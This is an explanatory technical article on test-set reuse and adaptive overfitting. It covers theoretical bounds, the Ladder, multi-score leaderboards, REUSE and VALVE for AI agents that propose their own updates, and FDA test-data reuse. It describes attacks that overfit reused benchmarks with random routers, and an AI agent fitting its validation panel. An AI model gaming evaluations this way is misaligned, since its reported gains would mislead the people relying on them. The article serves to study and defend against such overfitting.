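Hardt and Ullman, in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis Is Hard* (2014), and Steinke and Ullman, in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2015), proved that no method can do much better than √T if it must score every submission accurately. Together, their results give a minimum size of about

min(√T, √(ln|X|)) / ε

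where |X| is the number of different cases that could occur. This applies even to systems with unlimited computing power, but the √T term requires ln|X| to be at least about T. Real data often meet this condition. A case made of 1,000 bytes can take 2^8000 values, so ln|X| is about 5,500, which is enough for several thousand submissions.

When there are fewer possible cases, a system could in principle answer exponentially many submissions, but the known methods take too much computing time to be practical. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient system can accurately answer many more than n² submissions from an attacker who knows the population.

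These bounds describe extreme attacks. In the usual construction, each case contains a secret key, and the attacker encrypts her submissions so that the system can read their results only on the test cases it holds. Ordinary developers don't do this. However, Cohen and colleagues report that later work found about the same n² limit even when the attacker has no secret knowledge of the population.

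The Ladder's logarithmic growth doesn't contradict these results, because the Ladder doesn't report an accurate score for every submission.

Without noise, the test set must grow almost linearly with T to withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power. Cohen and colleagues extended this result to systems with limited randomness. They showed that a system with b random bits fails after about n·ln n + b submissions. The attacker works out how the system would respond with every possible test set, then chooses submissions whose answers each rule out a fixed share of those sets, so she soon knows the examples. Against attackers with limited computing power, a system can derive enough apparent randomness from the test set itself to support about n² submissions.

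Until 2026, the best known method for scoring T submissions to within a tolerance of ε needed √T/ε² examples, while the lower bound was √T/ε. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap up to logarithmic factors, with a proof verified in the proof checker Lean. Its method needs about √T/ε + 1/ε² examples. Scoring a single submission already takes about 1/ε², so a test set for as many as 1/ε² submissions, or 10,000 at a one-point tolerance, needs to be larger only by logarithmic factors.

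Earlier methods kept each answer close to the score on the test set. Gribelyuk and colleagues require it to be close only to the population score, and they get there by giving the test examples unequal weights:

1. The system divides the test set into blocks and answers each submission from a weighted average over the first block.
2. It compares each block's prediction with that of the next block. If they differ too much, it adjusts the weights to bring them closer together.
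3. Each adjustment moves the weights towards a set that would give accurate answers for the whole session, so the number of adjustments is limited.
4. Later blocks need fewer adjustments, so the system can keep their contents better hidden and use them to check the earlier blocks.

This result doesn't give a usable test set size, because the theorem includes an unspecified power of ln(2T/(εδ)). For 10,000 submissions, a tolerance of one percentage point and 99% confidence, that logarithm is about 19, and its cube, for example, is about 7,000.

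### When square-root growth saves labels

The constants are explicit for Gaussian noise. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* restates the transfer theorem of Bassily and colleagues, which requires a privacy loss of at most ε/64 and noise of at most ε/8. Measuring 1,000 submissions to within one percentage point with 99% confidence would then take about 5.1 billion examples. Using a new test set for each submission would take fewer examples in total until about 3.5 million submissions.

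The proof with the imagined test set gives much smaller numbers. Suppose we allow 0.45 points of error for the noise, 0.45 for the effect of each example on the answers, and the remaining 0.1 for rare failures. The required size is then approximately

n ≈ (9.9/ε²) · √(13.6·T·(13.6 + ln T))

For 1,000 submissions, noisy scores require 52 million examples and new test sets require 61 million. The two methods require the same number of examples at about 750 submissions. A looser tolerance hardly changes the comparison, because both sizes grow with 1/ε². At a tolerance of five points, 1,000 submissions require 1.9 million examples with noisy scores and 2.4 million with new test sets.

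The regular meter with five signals needs fewer examples than noisy scores up to about 50,000 submissions, but it gives the developer only a range for each validation gap.

The table compares the methods at a one-point tolerance and 99% confidence.

| Method | What the developer learns | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models finished in advance | Every exact score, at the end | 49,500 | 61,000 | 84,100 |
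| Ladder | The best score so far | 2.5 million | 7.9 million | 23 million |
| Regular meter | One of five ranges per submission | 832,000 | 8.1 million | 805 million |
| Gaussian noise | A noisy score per submission | 16 million | 52 million | 578 million |
| New test sets | An exact score per submission | 5.0 million | 61 million | 8.4 billion |

Square-root growth therefore saves labels only when the number required is already enormous. At two seconds per label, 52 million labels would take one person about 3,600 working days. The Ladder saves far more labels in long sessions, but at 100 submissions it needs three times as many examples as the regular meter because it distinguishes 301 levels. An incremental meter with five signals would need only about 175,000 examples for 1,000 submissions.

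A team can often save more test examples by reacting to results less often. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) calls a sequence of questions r-round adaptive if it consists of r batches and no question depends on answers from its own batch. A team that works this way can draw a new test set for each batch, which takes r·ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²) examples in total. For 1,000 submissions in ten batches, that is about 610,000 examples. The developers can see all of a batch's exact scores once the batch is finished. The majority vote of random guesses takes only two batches, so two test sets totaling about 122,000 examples would keep its final score accurate to within a point.

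## What happens when the test set reports several scores?

The Ladder can support many submissions because few of them set a new record, but that reasoning applies to a single ranking. Benchmarks for language models usually cover several tasks, and a model with an ordinary average may be the best at translation, or the best for someone who cares mostly about mathematics. Each additional ranking gives developers more chances to learn about the test set.

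*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) derives how many more examples a test set needs when models are scored on several criteria. The benchmark measures each model's loss on d criteria, such as its error rates on d tasks. A weighting gives each criterion a share of the total weight, and models are ranked by their weighted average loss. After each submission, a user names a weighting, and the system reports the lowest weighted loss of any model so far. Developers and users may both base their choices on everything they have seen. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all T reported values are within ε of the lowest population loss among the models so far, under the requested weighting. With one criterion, this is the problem that the Ladder solves.

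Some users do want to choose their own weights. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two language models. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, and the models' ranking changed from topic to topic. The researchers built a prototype leaderboard on which users select topics, weight them and see the new ranking.

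### Frontier capacity

The required size of the test set depends on how many models can become the best, one after another, under some weighting. Allouah and Duchi consider sequences of profiles in which each new profile has, under some weighting that users may request, a weighted loss at least γ below that of every earlier one. The *frontier capacity* at margin γ is the length of the longest such sequence. The margin matters because a system accurate only to within ε can't reliably reveal improvements much smaller than ε.

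Their example has two criteria and three models:

| Profile | Loss with equal weights | Loss on the second criterion alone |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The second model beats the first by 0.1 with equal weights. The third beats both earlier models by at least 0.3 on the second criterion. All three therefore count towards the capacity at a margin of 0.1. The third model would not have changed a leaderboard that used only equal weights.

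The capacity rises quickly with the number of criteria. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and each model is perfect on five of them and always wrong on the other five. There are 252 ways to choose the five tasks, each giving a different model. If a user weights one model's five good tasks equally and ignores the rest, that model has a loss of 0, while every other model fails at least one of those tasks and has a loss of at least 0.2. All 252 models can therefore become the best by a margin of 0.2, in any order. With a single score, at most six models can do this, because each new one must lower the loss by 0.2. With a separate ranking for each task and no combined scores, the limit is 51.

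The margin in this example shrinks as the number of tasks grows, but Allouah and Duchi used error-correcting codes to construct profiles that stay well apart. They proved that the capacity grows exponentially with d even at a constant margin.

### From log T to √T

For a small enough fixed tolerance and failure probability, they proved that the required test set size n satisfies

c·[ln T + min(√T, e^(cd))] ≤ n ≤ C·min(e^(Cd)·(ln T + d), √T)

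where c and C are constants that do not depend on T or d. If d stays fixed while T grows, n grows like log T, as it does for the Ladder. Once d reaches a constant multiple of log T, n grows like √T, the rate for scoring every submission accurately. Between these two cases, the cost of adaptivity rises exponentially with d.

A few criteria are enough to lose the logarithmic growth, because log T grows so slowly. It only doubles when the number of submissions goes from a thousand to a million. But the theorem's constants are unspecified, so it doesn't give the number of criteria at which the growth stops being logarithmic for a particular benchmark.

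#### Why the lower bound holds

The proof shows that anyone could use such a leaderboard to get an accurate score for every submission, even though it guarantees only the best score. The √T lower bound of Steinke and Ullman therefore also applies to such a leaderboard.

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate a series of population averages μ₁, μ₂, …, each between −1 and 1, and may choose each average after seeing the estimates of earlier ones.

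1. Before the session, she lists profiles b₁, b₂, … and weightings w₁, w₂, … such that each profile beats all earlier ones by γ under its own weighting.
2. For question t, she submits a model whose loss on every criterion is (1 − 2ρ) times the loss in b_t, plus ρ(1 + μ_t), where ρ = γ/4. The answer she wants therefore shifts all of the model's losses by the same small amount.
3. The shift is too small to cancel the margin, so her new model is the best under w_t whatever the value of μ_t.
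4. The system has to report the new model's weighted loss. She subtracts the part she already knows, divides by ρ and has an estimate of μ_t.

With γ = 0.2, the shift is between 0 and 0.1, and the new model still leads by at least 0.08. She can work out each answer to within 4ε/γ from a leaderboard that is accurate to within ε. She can ask as many questions as there are profiles on her list, which is 252 with the ten-task benchmark.

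Every weighting in this proof comes from a list written before the session, so the √T dependence would remain even if users couldn't change their weights in response to results. The proof also works with ordinary classifiers whose answers are either right or wrong.

#### Why naming only the winner does not help

Even if a benchmark hides all the scores and announces only which model is best under each weighting, the analyst can still recover the averages by binary search. She submits two models with the same underlying profile, one containing the unknown average μ_t and the other a known threshold, say 0. Both beat all the earlier models, so she can tell from the announced winner whether μ_t is above or below the threshold, apart from a small error. She then repeats the comparison with a new profile and a threshold in the middle of the remaining range.

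If γ = 0.2 and the system may select a model up to 0.001 worse than the true best, five comparisons locate μ_t to within 0.08, using ten submissions instead of one. The number of submissions per question does not grow with T, so the √T growth remains.

### The Frontier Ladder

The upper bound comes from a method that extends the Ladder to several criteria. Hardt had already added noise to the Ladder for a single score, and the Frontier Ladder uses the same principle:

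1. The system starts with a placeholder profile that has a loss of 1 on every criterion.
2. For each submission, it finds the weighting under which the new model improves most on the profiles in its list.
3. It compares that improvement with a threshold of ε/20, adding noise to the comparison. If the improvement is too small, the list stays the same.
4. Otherwise, the system adds a noisy copy of the model's test profile to the list.
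5. It answers each user's request from the list alone.

Step 2 has to consider every weighting, not only the one the current user requested. Suppose the list contains (0, 1) and a model with profile (1, 0) arrives while a user is asking about the first criterion. The new model looks useless, but it will be the best for a user who asks about the second.

Each profile on the list beats the earlier ones by at least ε/40 under some weighting, so the frontier capacity at that margin limits the length of the list. If the limit is L, the required test set size grows roughly as √L, plus a term in log T. For a fixed number of criteria, L doesn't depend on T, so the required size grows logarithmically with T. If L exceeds T, the system can instead add noise to every answer, and the required size grows as √T.

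The system can also publish the whole list, at about the same cost in examples, and let users apply their own weights.

The logarithmic growth may begin only in extremely long sessions. For two criteria and a tolerance of five points, Allouah and Duchi's general proof limits the capacity to at most 801² profiles, or about 640,000. With fewer submissions than that, their formula guarantees no improvement over adding noise to every answer. The true capacity may be much smaller, and they leave open how it depends on the margin.

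### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also tested whether several scores make a practical attack easier. They built thousands of random routers, each of which picks one of two real language models to answer each prompt. When only one of the two models is right, picking between them is like guessing a yes-or-no label, so a majority vote of lucky routers can overfit just as a majority vote of lucky guesses can. They could score every router from archived results without running a model.

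They compared two kinds of feedback, both already restricted:

- **Single score.** The attacker sees a router's average score only if it sets a new record.
- **Non-dominated profiles.** The attacker sees a router's scores on all the tasks, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one.

With a single score, the attacker kept the routers that set records. With profiles, she kept the visible routers whose average loss was below the midpoint of the two models' losses. Her final router, the only submission that depended on feedback, sent each prompt to the model that most of the kept routers chose.

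The benchmarks were HELM Capabilities, HELM Lite, the Open LLM Leaderboard and *LiveBench*, whose six categories include mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks. In each of 250 trials, the researchers randomly divided the examples into a reused test set and a held-out set about twice as large. They had used a third set to choose the two models for the routers.

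The score gap in the table is the largest difference during a trial between the best published score on the reused set and the best score on the held-out set. Ninety percent of trials had a gap no larger than the figure shown. A false winner is a final router that ranks first among the real models on the reused set but not on the held-out set.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused examples | Gap, profiles (points) | Gap, single score (points) | False winners, profiles | False winners, single score |
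|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 8.4 | 4.1 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out set in any trial, so every first place a final router took on the reused set was false. On HELM Lite, the final router with profile feedback ranked 1.02 on average on the reused set and 4.06 on the held-out set.

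HELM Lite also shows most clearly why the profiles helped. With a single score, almost no random router beat the real models, so the attacker learned practically nothing. With ten task scores, an average of 12,964 routers, about 40% of those she tried, were non-dominated. On the other three benchmarks, she saw about two random routers per trial with a single score and between 529 and 1,787 with profiles.

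Part of each gap is ordinary sampling error. For one model finished in advance and scored on 204 equally weighted examples, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of up to 9.5 points at 95% confidence, so LiveBench's gap of 10.5 points is not remarkable in itself. Comparing the two kinds of feedback is more informative, because both attacks used the same routers and data splits. Profile feedback increased the gap by 2.5 to 3.3 points on three benchmarks and by 8.5 points on Open LLM.

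A simulation tested the effect of the number of criteria alone, using random labels, 2,000 test examples and 4,096 submissions. With more criteria, the attacker could see more of the chance differences between random classifiers. With 36 criteria, she could see all of them, and the error was more than four times that of a single-score leaderboard.

#### Requiring a margin

The natural defence is to report a profile only if it improves on all earlier ones by some margin under some weighting. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a percentage point reduced false winners from 93.2% to 66.8% with profile feedback, and from 56.0% to 8.4% with a single score. Larger margins reduced them further, but they also hide real improvements, so the published best score falls behind the true one. With profile feedback, the score error eventually rose again on three of the four benchmarks as the margin grew.

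#### What the attacks leave open

Allouah and Duchi present the attacks as evidence of a weakness but do not determine how often it affects ordinary development, in which developers do not submit thousands of random routers. Measuring the risk would require tracing which task scores influenced later models and checking on new examples whether the gains were real.

The results do weaken one reason to trust reused benchmarks. Blum and Hardt suggested that benchmarks survive reuse partly because developers respond only when a model is clearly better than the previous best, as if they were using the Ladder. The router attacker with profile feedback also sees only models that are new in some respect, but she still overfits. We therefore can't conclude that a benchmark with ten scores is safe to reuse just because benchmarks with one score have been.

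### Sizing a benchmark that publishes task scores

Counting feedback histories gives usable test set sizes for short sessions, and the sizes depend on whether the scores share examples. If five criteria, such as correctness, tone and length, apply to the same answers and the developer receives one of five signals on each, a submission can produce 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations of signals. The count is much smaller if the scores come from five tasks, each with its own independent sample. Feedback on translation examples, for instance, contains no information about which mathematics examples the labellers drew, so each task's tree of feedback histories branches only on that task's signals. The union bound then divides δ among the five tasks.

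The table gives the sizes for ten submissions without a scored baseline, with ε = δ = 0.01.

| Feedback after each submission | Examples |
|---|---|
| One signal on one score | 100,000 |
| Five signals, a separate sample for each task | 108,000 per task, 540,000 in total |
| Five signals, all from the same examples | 397,000 |
| All five exact scores, a new shared test set each time | 461,000 |

Reusing the test set saves only about 14% of the examples when they are shared, and the developer gives up exact scores to get that saving. With separate samples, reporting on all the tasks makes each sample only about 8% larger.

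These sizes are also large enough for any weighted average of the five task scores, because if every score is within a point of its population value, so is the average.

For longer sessions, a team can run one Ladder per task on separate samples. For 1,000 submissions at a tolerance of five points and 99% confidence, running five Ladders adds fewer than 1,000 examples per task to the 106,000 needed for a single Ladder. But this reports only the best score on each task, so a good all-round model can go unnoticed. In the two-criterion example, the model with a loss of 0.4 on both criteria would set no record if it arrived after the two specialists, although it is the best with equal weights. Reporting it would reveal its score on each task even though it set no record on either, and the √T lower bound relies on releases of that kind. If users can wait, the labellers can release every model's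 task scores when the session ends, and users can then apply any weights.

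## How can one test set certify a series of accepted improvements?

The test set sizes given so far keep scores accurate, either for every submission or for the best one. Many teams only need to know that each change they accept improves the system on the population, and can do without accurate scores for the changes they reject. The required size then depends mainly on the number of changes they accept.

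### Why rejections cost little

Suppose an AI agent improves a system in rounds. In each round it proposes K candidate versions, and the evaluator either accepts one or rejects them all. The agent learns only this decision. Each round can end in K + 1 ways, so there are (K + 1)^(t−1) possible histories before round t.

Most of those histories contain many acceptances. If only p of the earlier rounds ended in an acceptance, there are C(t − 1, p) ways to choose those rounds and K^p ways to choose the accepted candidates, so the number of histories is

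C(t − 1, p) · K^p

With eight candidates per round and three acceptances before round 200, this is about 660 million. The total number of histories is about 10^190.

The agent may try a different idea after a rejection, but there is still only one possible history with 50 rejections in a row. Another rejection only adds one more round in which an acceptance could have occurred, whereas an acceptance adds far more possible histories, because it could have come in any round and could have been any of the K candidates.

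### REUSE

Sun and colleagues turned this count into an acceptance procedure called REUSE. For a failure probability α set for the whole run, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − α that every accepted version is better on the population than the version it replaced. The guarantee requires a test set that is independent of the starting system and influences the agent only through its acceptance decisions.

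#### Comparing two versions

On pass-or-fail tasks, REUSE uses a paired sign test, the coin-flip comparison described earlier. It counts the candidate's wins (tasks where only the candidate succeeds) and its losses (tasks where only the current system succeeds). It accepts the candidate only if the chance of that many wins from fair coin flips is small enough. If several candidates pass in one round, REUSE accepts the one with the largest measured gain.

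For one comparison with a 5% chance of error, 527 wins against 473 losses would be enough. A long run needs much stronger evidence because the agent could have reached many different comparisons.

#### Dividing the error budget

REUSE gives each candidate comparison in round t, after p acceptances, the error probability

δ(t, p) = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)]

The factors 1/[t(t + 1)] divide α among the rounds. Their sum never exceeds 1, however long the run lasts, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1. The team therefore doesn't have to fix the number of rounds in advance, which ease.ml/meter requires. The factors 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] divide each round's share among the possible numbers of earlier acceptances in the same way. The rest of the denominator is the number of histories times K, the number of candidates in the current round.

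As in the tree of possible models, each history determines the next comparisons whichever tasks are in the test set, so each comparison fails with probability at most δ(t, p). The proof then adds up these probabilities:

1. Round t has C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1) possible comparisons after p acceptances. Their failure probabilities add up to at most α / [t(t + 1)(p + 1)(p + 2)].
2. Adding these amounts over all rounds and all numbers of acceptances gives at most α, which therefore also limits the chance of any false acceptance in the actual run.

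REUSE allocates half of each δ(t, p) to the sign test and half to a lower limit on the size of the gain. For tasks with partial credit, it replaces the sign test with a lower limit of this kind and accepts a candidate only if the limit is above a chosen minimum gain.

#### The smallest gain it can detect

For large test sets, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is still about √(2dL/n), where d is the share of the population on which the two versions have different outcomes. L is now ln(2/δ(t, p)), so it depends on how the error budget is divided.

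At round 200, after three acceptances, with K = 8, n = 10,000, d = 0.1 and α = 0.05, δ(t, p) is about 1.2 × 10^−17 and L is 39.7, so the smallest detectable gain is 2.8 percentage points. The exact sign test has a slightly lower threshold. If the two versions differ on 1,000 test tasks, the candidate needs 635 wins against 365 losses to pass, a measured gain of 2.7 points. A candidate with a true gain of 2.7 points would pass about half the time, and one with a true gain of 3.3 points would pass about 97% of the time.

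The table shows how the threshold changes during a run with the same settings.

| Round | Earlier acceptances | L | Smallest detectable gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 0 | 17.1 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 3 | 39.7 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 10 | 79.6 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 47.7 | 3.1 |

After 199 straight rejections, the threshold is about 0.6 points higher than at the start. If three of those rounds end in acceptance instead, it rises by another point. Extending the run from 200 rounds to 1,000 adds 0.3 points if there are no further acceptances. If REUSE gave every possible history in round 200 the same share of the budget, a candidate would have to gain almost nine points to be accepted, and the largest possible gain is ten points when two versions differ on 10% of tasks.

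Detecting small improvements still takes a large test set. A one-point gain in round 200, after three acceptances, would require about 79,000 tasks. The procedure requires the most evidence late in a run, when the remaining gains are usually smaller.

#### Could a better rule avoid this?

Sun and colleagues showed that, for a broad class of threshold rules, the required evidence has to grow at about this rate. Their proof uses an attack that resembles the majority vote of random guesses:

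1. The agent makes a random change that raises the score on some tasks and lowers it on others, with no effect on average.
2. It combines this change with a small real improvement, just large enough that the candidate passes only if the random change happens to suit the test tasks.
3. Each acceptance is then a true improvement, but it also tells the agent that this random change was a lucky one.
4. After P acceptances, the agent applies all P lucky changes a second time, with no real improvement added.

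The final candidate is no better on the population, but its lucky changes add up to a higher score on the test set. To stop this attack, L must grow roughly in proportion to P, as it does in REUSE. The attack needs scores with partial credit, so the result doesn't show that every rule for pass-or-fail tasks must be this strict.

#### How much the system has improved in total

Each accepted version has a lower limit on its gain, so REUSE can add these limits to get a guaranteed total. It can also compare the current version directly with the starting one, using a separate error budget. This direct comparison has one margin of error instead of one per acceptance. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, it gave the higher guarantee in all 60 runs. With 10,000 test examples, the average true gain was 7.2 points, of which adding the limits guaranteed 2.7 and the direct comparison guaranteed 5.3.

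The agent must not see these totals during the run, since they would reveal more about the test set than the decisions do.

### Testing REUSE on a classification task

The experiment used Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from features such as elevation and soil. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, tried to improve a classifier that separates one forest type from the other six. In each of 200 rounds, it proposed up to eight new configurations, each changing at most two settings. Sun and colleagues ran every method 30 times with 2,000 test examples and 30 times with 10,000. They estimated the true gain from each accepted change on 50,000 other examples and counted the acceptance as false if that estimate was zero or negative.

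The table compares four acceptance rules. Gains are in percentage points, and the false acceptances are totals over 30 runs.

| Rule | Gain, n = 2,000 | Acceptances per run | False acceptances | Gain, n = 10,000 | Acceptances per run | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best score | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| Test each candidate at 5% | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
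| Split 5% evenly over 1,600 tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

Accepting whatever scored best led to a false acceptance about one time in five or six. A test set five times as large hardly reduced the number. REUSE made no false acceptances among 274. (Some very small changes may be on the wrong side of the line, because even 50,000 examples can't reliably separate a tiny gain from a tiny loss.)

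However, false acceptances did little damage to the final system. Accepting the best score produced the same average accuracy as REUSE, and its worst single acceptance lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On this task, REUSE's advantage was that it let the team trust each step and put a lower limit on the total gain.

Testing each candidate at 5% also led to only seven false acceptances in 60 runs, even though this rule has no guarantee. It would have led to dozens per run if all 1,600 candidates in a run had been exactly as good as the current system. The count was probably this low because most of the candidates were clearly worse.

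#### Why the even split gained so little

At n = 2,000, REUSE gained three times as much as the even split, but the way it counts histories does not explain the difference. The REUSE agent first collected changes in a draft and checked them on 20,000 development examples. In a follow-up with ten new runs at this size, the evaluator used the test set only about four times per run. Fewer tests leave more of the error budget for each one, and a draft that combines several changes can gain more than any one of them. Under the even split, each candidate had to pass the test on its own and could change at most two settings.

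Sun and colleagues also ran a version of REUSE that, in every round, took the candidate that did best on the development data and evaluated it on the test set. It made no false acceptances either, but it accepted only 1.0 change per run at n = 2,000 and 3.3 at n = 10,000, compared with 1.3 and 6.5 for the even split. Comparing the two ways of dividing the budget directly would require using the same development stage for both.

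The test set still caught bad changes when the development stage was weak. With only 500 development examples and a lower bar for submitting a draft, REUSE rejected all nine drafts that were no better than the current system and accepted 47 others, all of them true improvements. When the researchers instead told the agent that every draft had passed, without testing any, five of the ten runs included at least one false acceptance.

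These results all come from one classification task and one small language model choosing settings from a short list. A stronger agent that can rewrite code has many more ways to fit a test set, so the weaker rules' low error rate may not carry over. REUSE's guarantee would still apply, provided its two conditions hold.

### How large a panel does a coding agent need?

Coding tasks are expensive to run, so their test sets are much smaller. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that improve by writing down lessons from earlier tasks while the language model stays the same. Its system, VALVE, tests each proposed set of lessons on the same 50 tasks, with three attempts at each. It keeps the lessons only if the measured success rate rises by at least two percentage points.

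Like the Ladder's step size, this minimum limits how often the recorded score can change. A system that starts at 60% can accept at most 20 updates, however many it proposes. The limit doesn't show that the updates are real improvements, since the agent could be fitting the panel.

To cover that possibility, Li and colleagues also count histories by their acceptances. If VALVE uses the panel at most T times, there are C(T, k) possible comparisons that could produce the kth acceptance. They give the kth acceptance a share δ/[k(k + 1)] of the total error δ, so

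L = ln(C(T, k) · k(k + 1)/δ)

Unlike REUSE, this calculation needs a limit on T from the start. It also gives a weaker guarantee, that no accepted update lowers the population success rate by more than a chosen amount γ.

Their sizing rule applies to any average of independent differences between two versions. Let s² be an upper limit on the variance of one task's difference, and M an upper limit on how far one difference can exceed its population average. The average is then too high by more than γ with probability at most e^(−L) if the number of tasks is at least

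N = (2c / (√(a + 4cγ) − √a))², where a = 2s²L and c = 2ML/3

For small γ, this is close to 2s²L/γ². The panel size comes from setting M = 1 + γ and replacing γ in the formula with γ plus the measured gain. If an update appears to gain 5.8 points but actually loses ten, the measurement is off by 15.8 points, and ruling out an error that large takes fewer tasks than ruling out a ten-point error.

Li and colleagues calculate how many tasks are needed for up to seven acceptances in 60 tests at 95% confidence, with s² = 0.025 and a measured gain of 5.8 points. Using Bennett's inequality directly, they find that keeping the loss from each accepted update within ten points takes 136 tasks, and keeping it within five takes 239. The formula above is slightly simpler but more cautious, and gives about 237 tasks for the ten-point limit. The approximation 2s²L/γ² gives only 54, so it is unsuitable for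 panels this small.

Even 136 tasks may be too few for planning, because the variance and the 5.8-point gain come from runs that had already finished. A team that counts only on the two-point minimum would need about 207. The number of tests matters less, since raising the limit from the 60 used in the experiments to 100 increases the requirement only from 136 tasks to 155.

The actual panels had 50 tasks. With the same variance and measured gain, a panel of that size guarantees only that a seventh accepted update lowers performance by no more than about 27 points, which is of little practical use.

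The results were much better than that. Over 12 combinations of language model and code repository, the average success rate on 100 separate tasks rose from 63.9% to 78.9% with the panel and to 64.9% without it. The average proposal lowered the success rate on the panel by 0.6 points, so an agent that kept everything was accepting many harmful updates. For one model and repository, the final success rate was 80% with no panel, 85% with a panel of ten tasks, 92.0% with 30 and 92.3% with 50. These figures come from a single series of runs, and changing the panel also changes which updates the agent proposes. Still, they suggest that a small panel can remove many bad updates even when it is far too small to certify the good ones.

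The separate 100 tasks give the stronger evidence of overall improvement. VALVE never used them for a decision, so the gain measured on them needs no correction for earlier feedback. That gain has a margin of error of 4.8 points at 95% confidence.

### Approving updates to medical software

Makers of medical software face the same problem with even scarcer data. Updating a hospital's risk model with new patient records can improve it or make it worse. Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018) write in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* that the developer would ideally evaluate each new version on new, independent test data.

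One alternative is to add noise to the test results, as methods based on differential privacy do. *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms* (Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues, 2021) studied test data reuse for the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher risk score than a random patient without it. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) cites that work in concluding that, in many applications, methods based on differential privacy need either prohibitively large test sets or very large amounts of noise.

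Feng and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead tell the developer only whether the evaluator approved each update. As with other pass or fail feedback, T updates give 2^T − 1 possible models. With 15 updates, splitting a 10% error budget evenly across the 32,767 possible models would leave each test a failure probability of about 0.000003.

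#### Reusing the error budget after an approval

Much of that budget goes to histories that never occur. Feng and colleagues recover some of it through alpha-recycling, which passes the budget of a successful test on to later tests.

A developer who expects every update to pass can use the simplest form. She assigns the full 10% error budget to the first update and, after each approval, transfers all of it to the next. If an update fails, none of the budget is left and the series ends. Every test can therefore use a 10% error level, and the chance of approving even one unacceptable update is at most 10%.

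This works because only one history has no rejections, so the models along it don't depend on the test set. The evaluator approves the first unacceptable model on that path with probability at most 10%, and it can't make a later mistake without approving that one. The probability that it ever approves an unacceptable model is therefore at most 10%, however long the series is.

A developer who expects some failures can reserve part of the budget for the tests that follow them. In the simulations, when a model was approved, 80% of its test's budget went to the next test. If that test failed, the one after it received 80% of the remainder, and so on.

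Approvals thus make later tests easier here but harder in REUSE. The two results are compatible because the attack on threshold rules needs many rejections between its acceptances, and a single rejection uses up the budget in the all-or-nothing series. Recycling also protects only against false approvals. The lower limits that REUSE calculates can be wrong even when the accepted version really is better, so recycling does not free the budget REUSE spends on them.

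Feng and colleagues save more of the budget by using the similarity between updates. Two models that make almost the same predictions tend to pass or fail together, so testing both carries less risk than testing two unrelated models. One of their procedures measures this similarity among the updates in a series of failures. In another, the developer specifies in advance how she would update the model if she ignored all test results. The more closely her real updates follow this plan, the less correction they need. The evaluator never reveals how the planned models score, and the guarantee holds even if the developer abandons the plan.

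#### What the simulations found

In one simulation, the starting model was already the best possible, so every update was unacceptable. The developer tried 50 updates on a test set of 100 cases and kept changing the model in whatever direction had been approved. Testing each update separately at a 10% error level approved at least one worse model in 75% of 400 runs. On average, those tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025. All the corrected procedures kept the rate of false approval at or below 10%.

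Another simulation measured how many good updates the procedures approved. The developer kept retraining on new data and could submit 15 updates to a test set of 800 cases. The even split approved an average of two, recycling alone 4.5, and recycling with the planned updates 5.5. The final models had an average AUC of 0.75 with the even split and 0.80 with the planned updates.

The developer's first update had to beat the original model's AUC, and each approval raised the required improvement by 0.01. A series of yes-or-no answers can therefore also certify the size of the total gain.

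Feng and colleagues then used intensive-care records to predict dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. They trained the first model on 40 admissions and tested 15 updates on another 500. Each update needed a higher AUC and an average predicted risk within five percentage points of the actual rate. The procedures ranked in the same order as before, but the differences between them were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

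#### What the regulator asks for

In its guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical scans, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe how they built up and have used their test data. According to FDA advice quoted by Innolitics, a consultancy, companies that want to reuse test data should control their staff's access to results for individual cases and subgroups, and may need a "firewall" to do so. Innolitics warns that the FDA could otherwise ask for a new test set, and says this could cost a company $100,000 to $500,000.

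Even with a firewall, the developers learn which versions passed, so the company must also count those decisions and divide its error budget accordingly.

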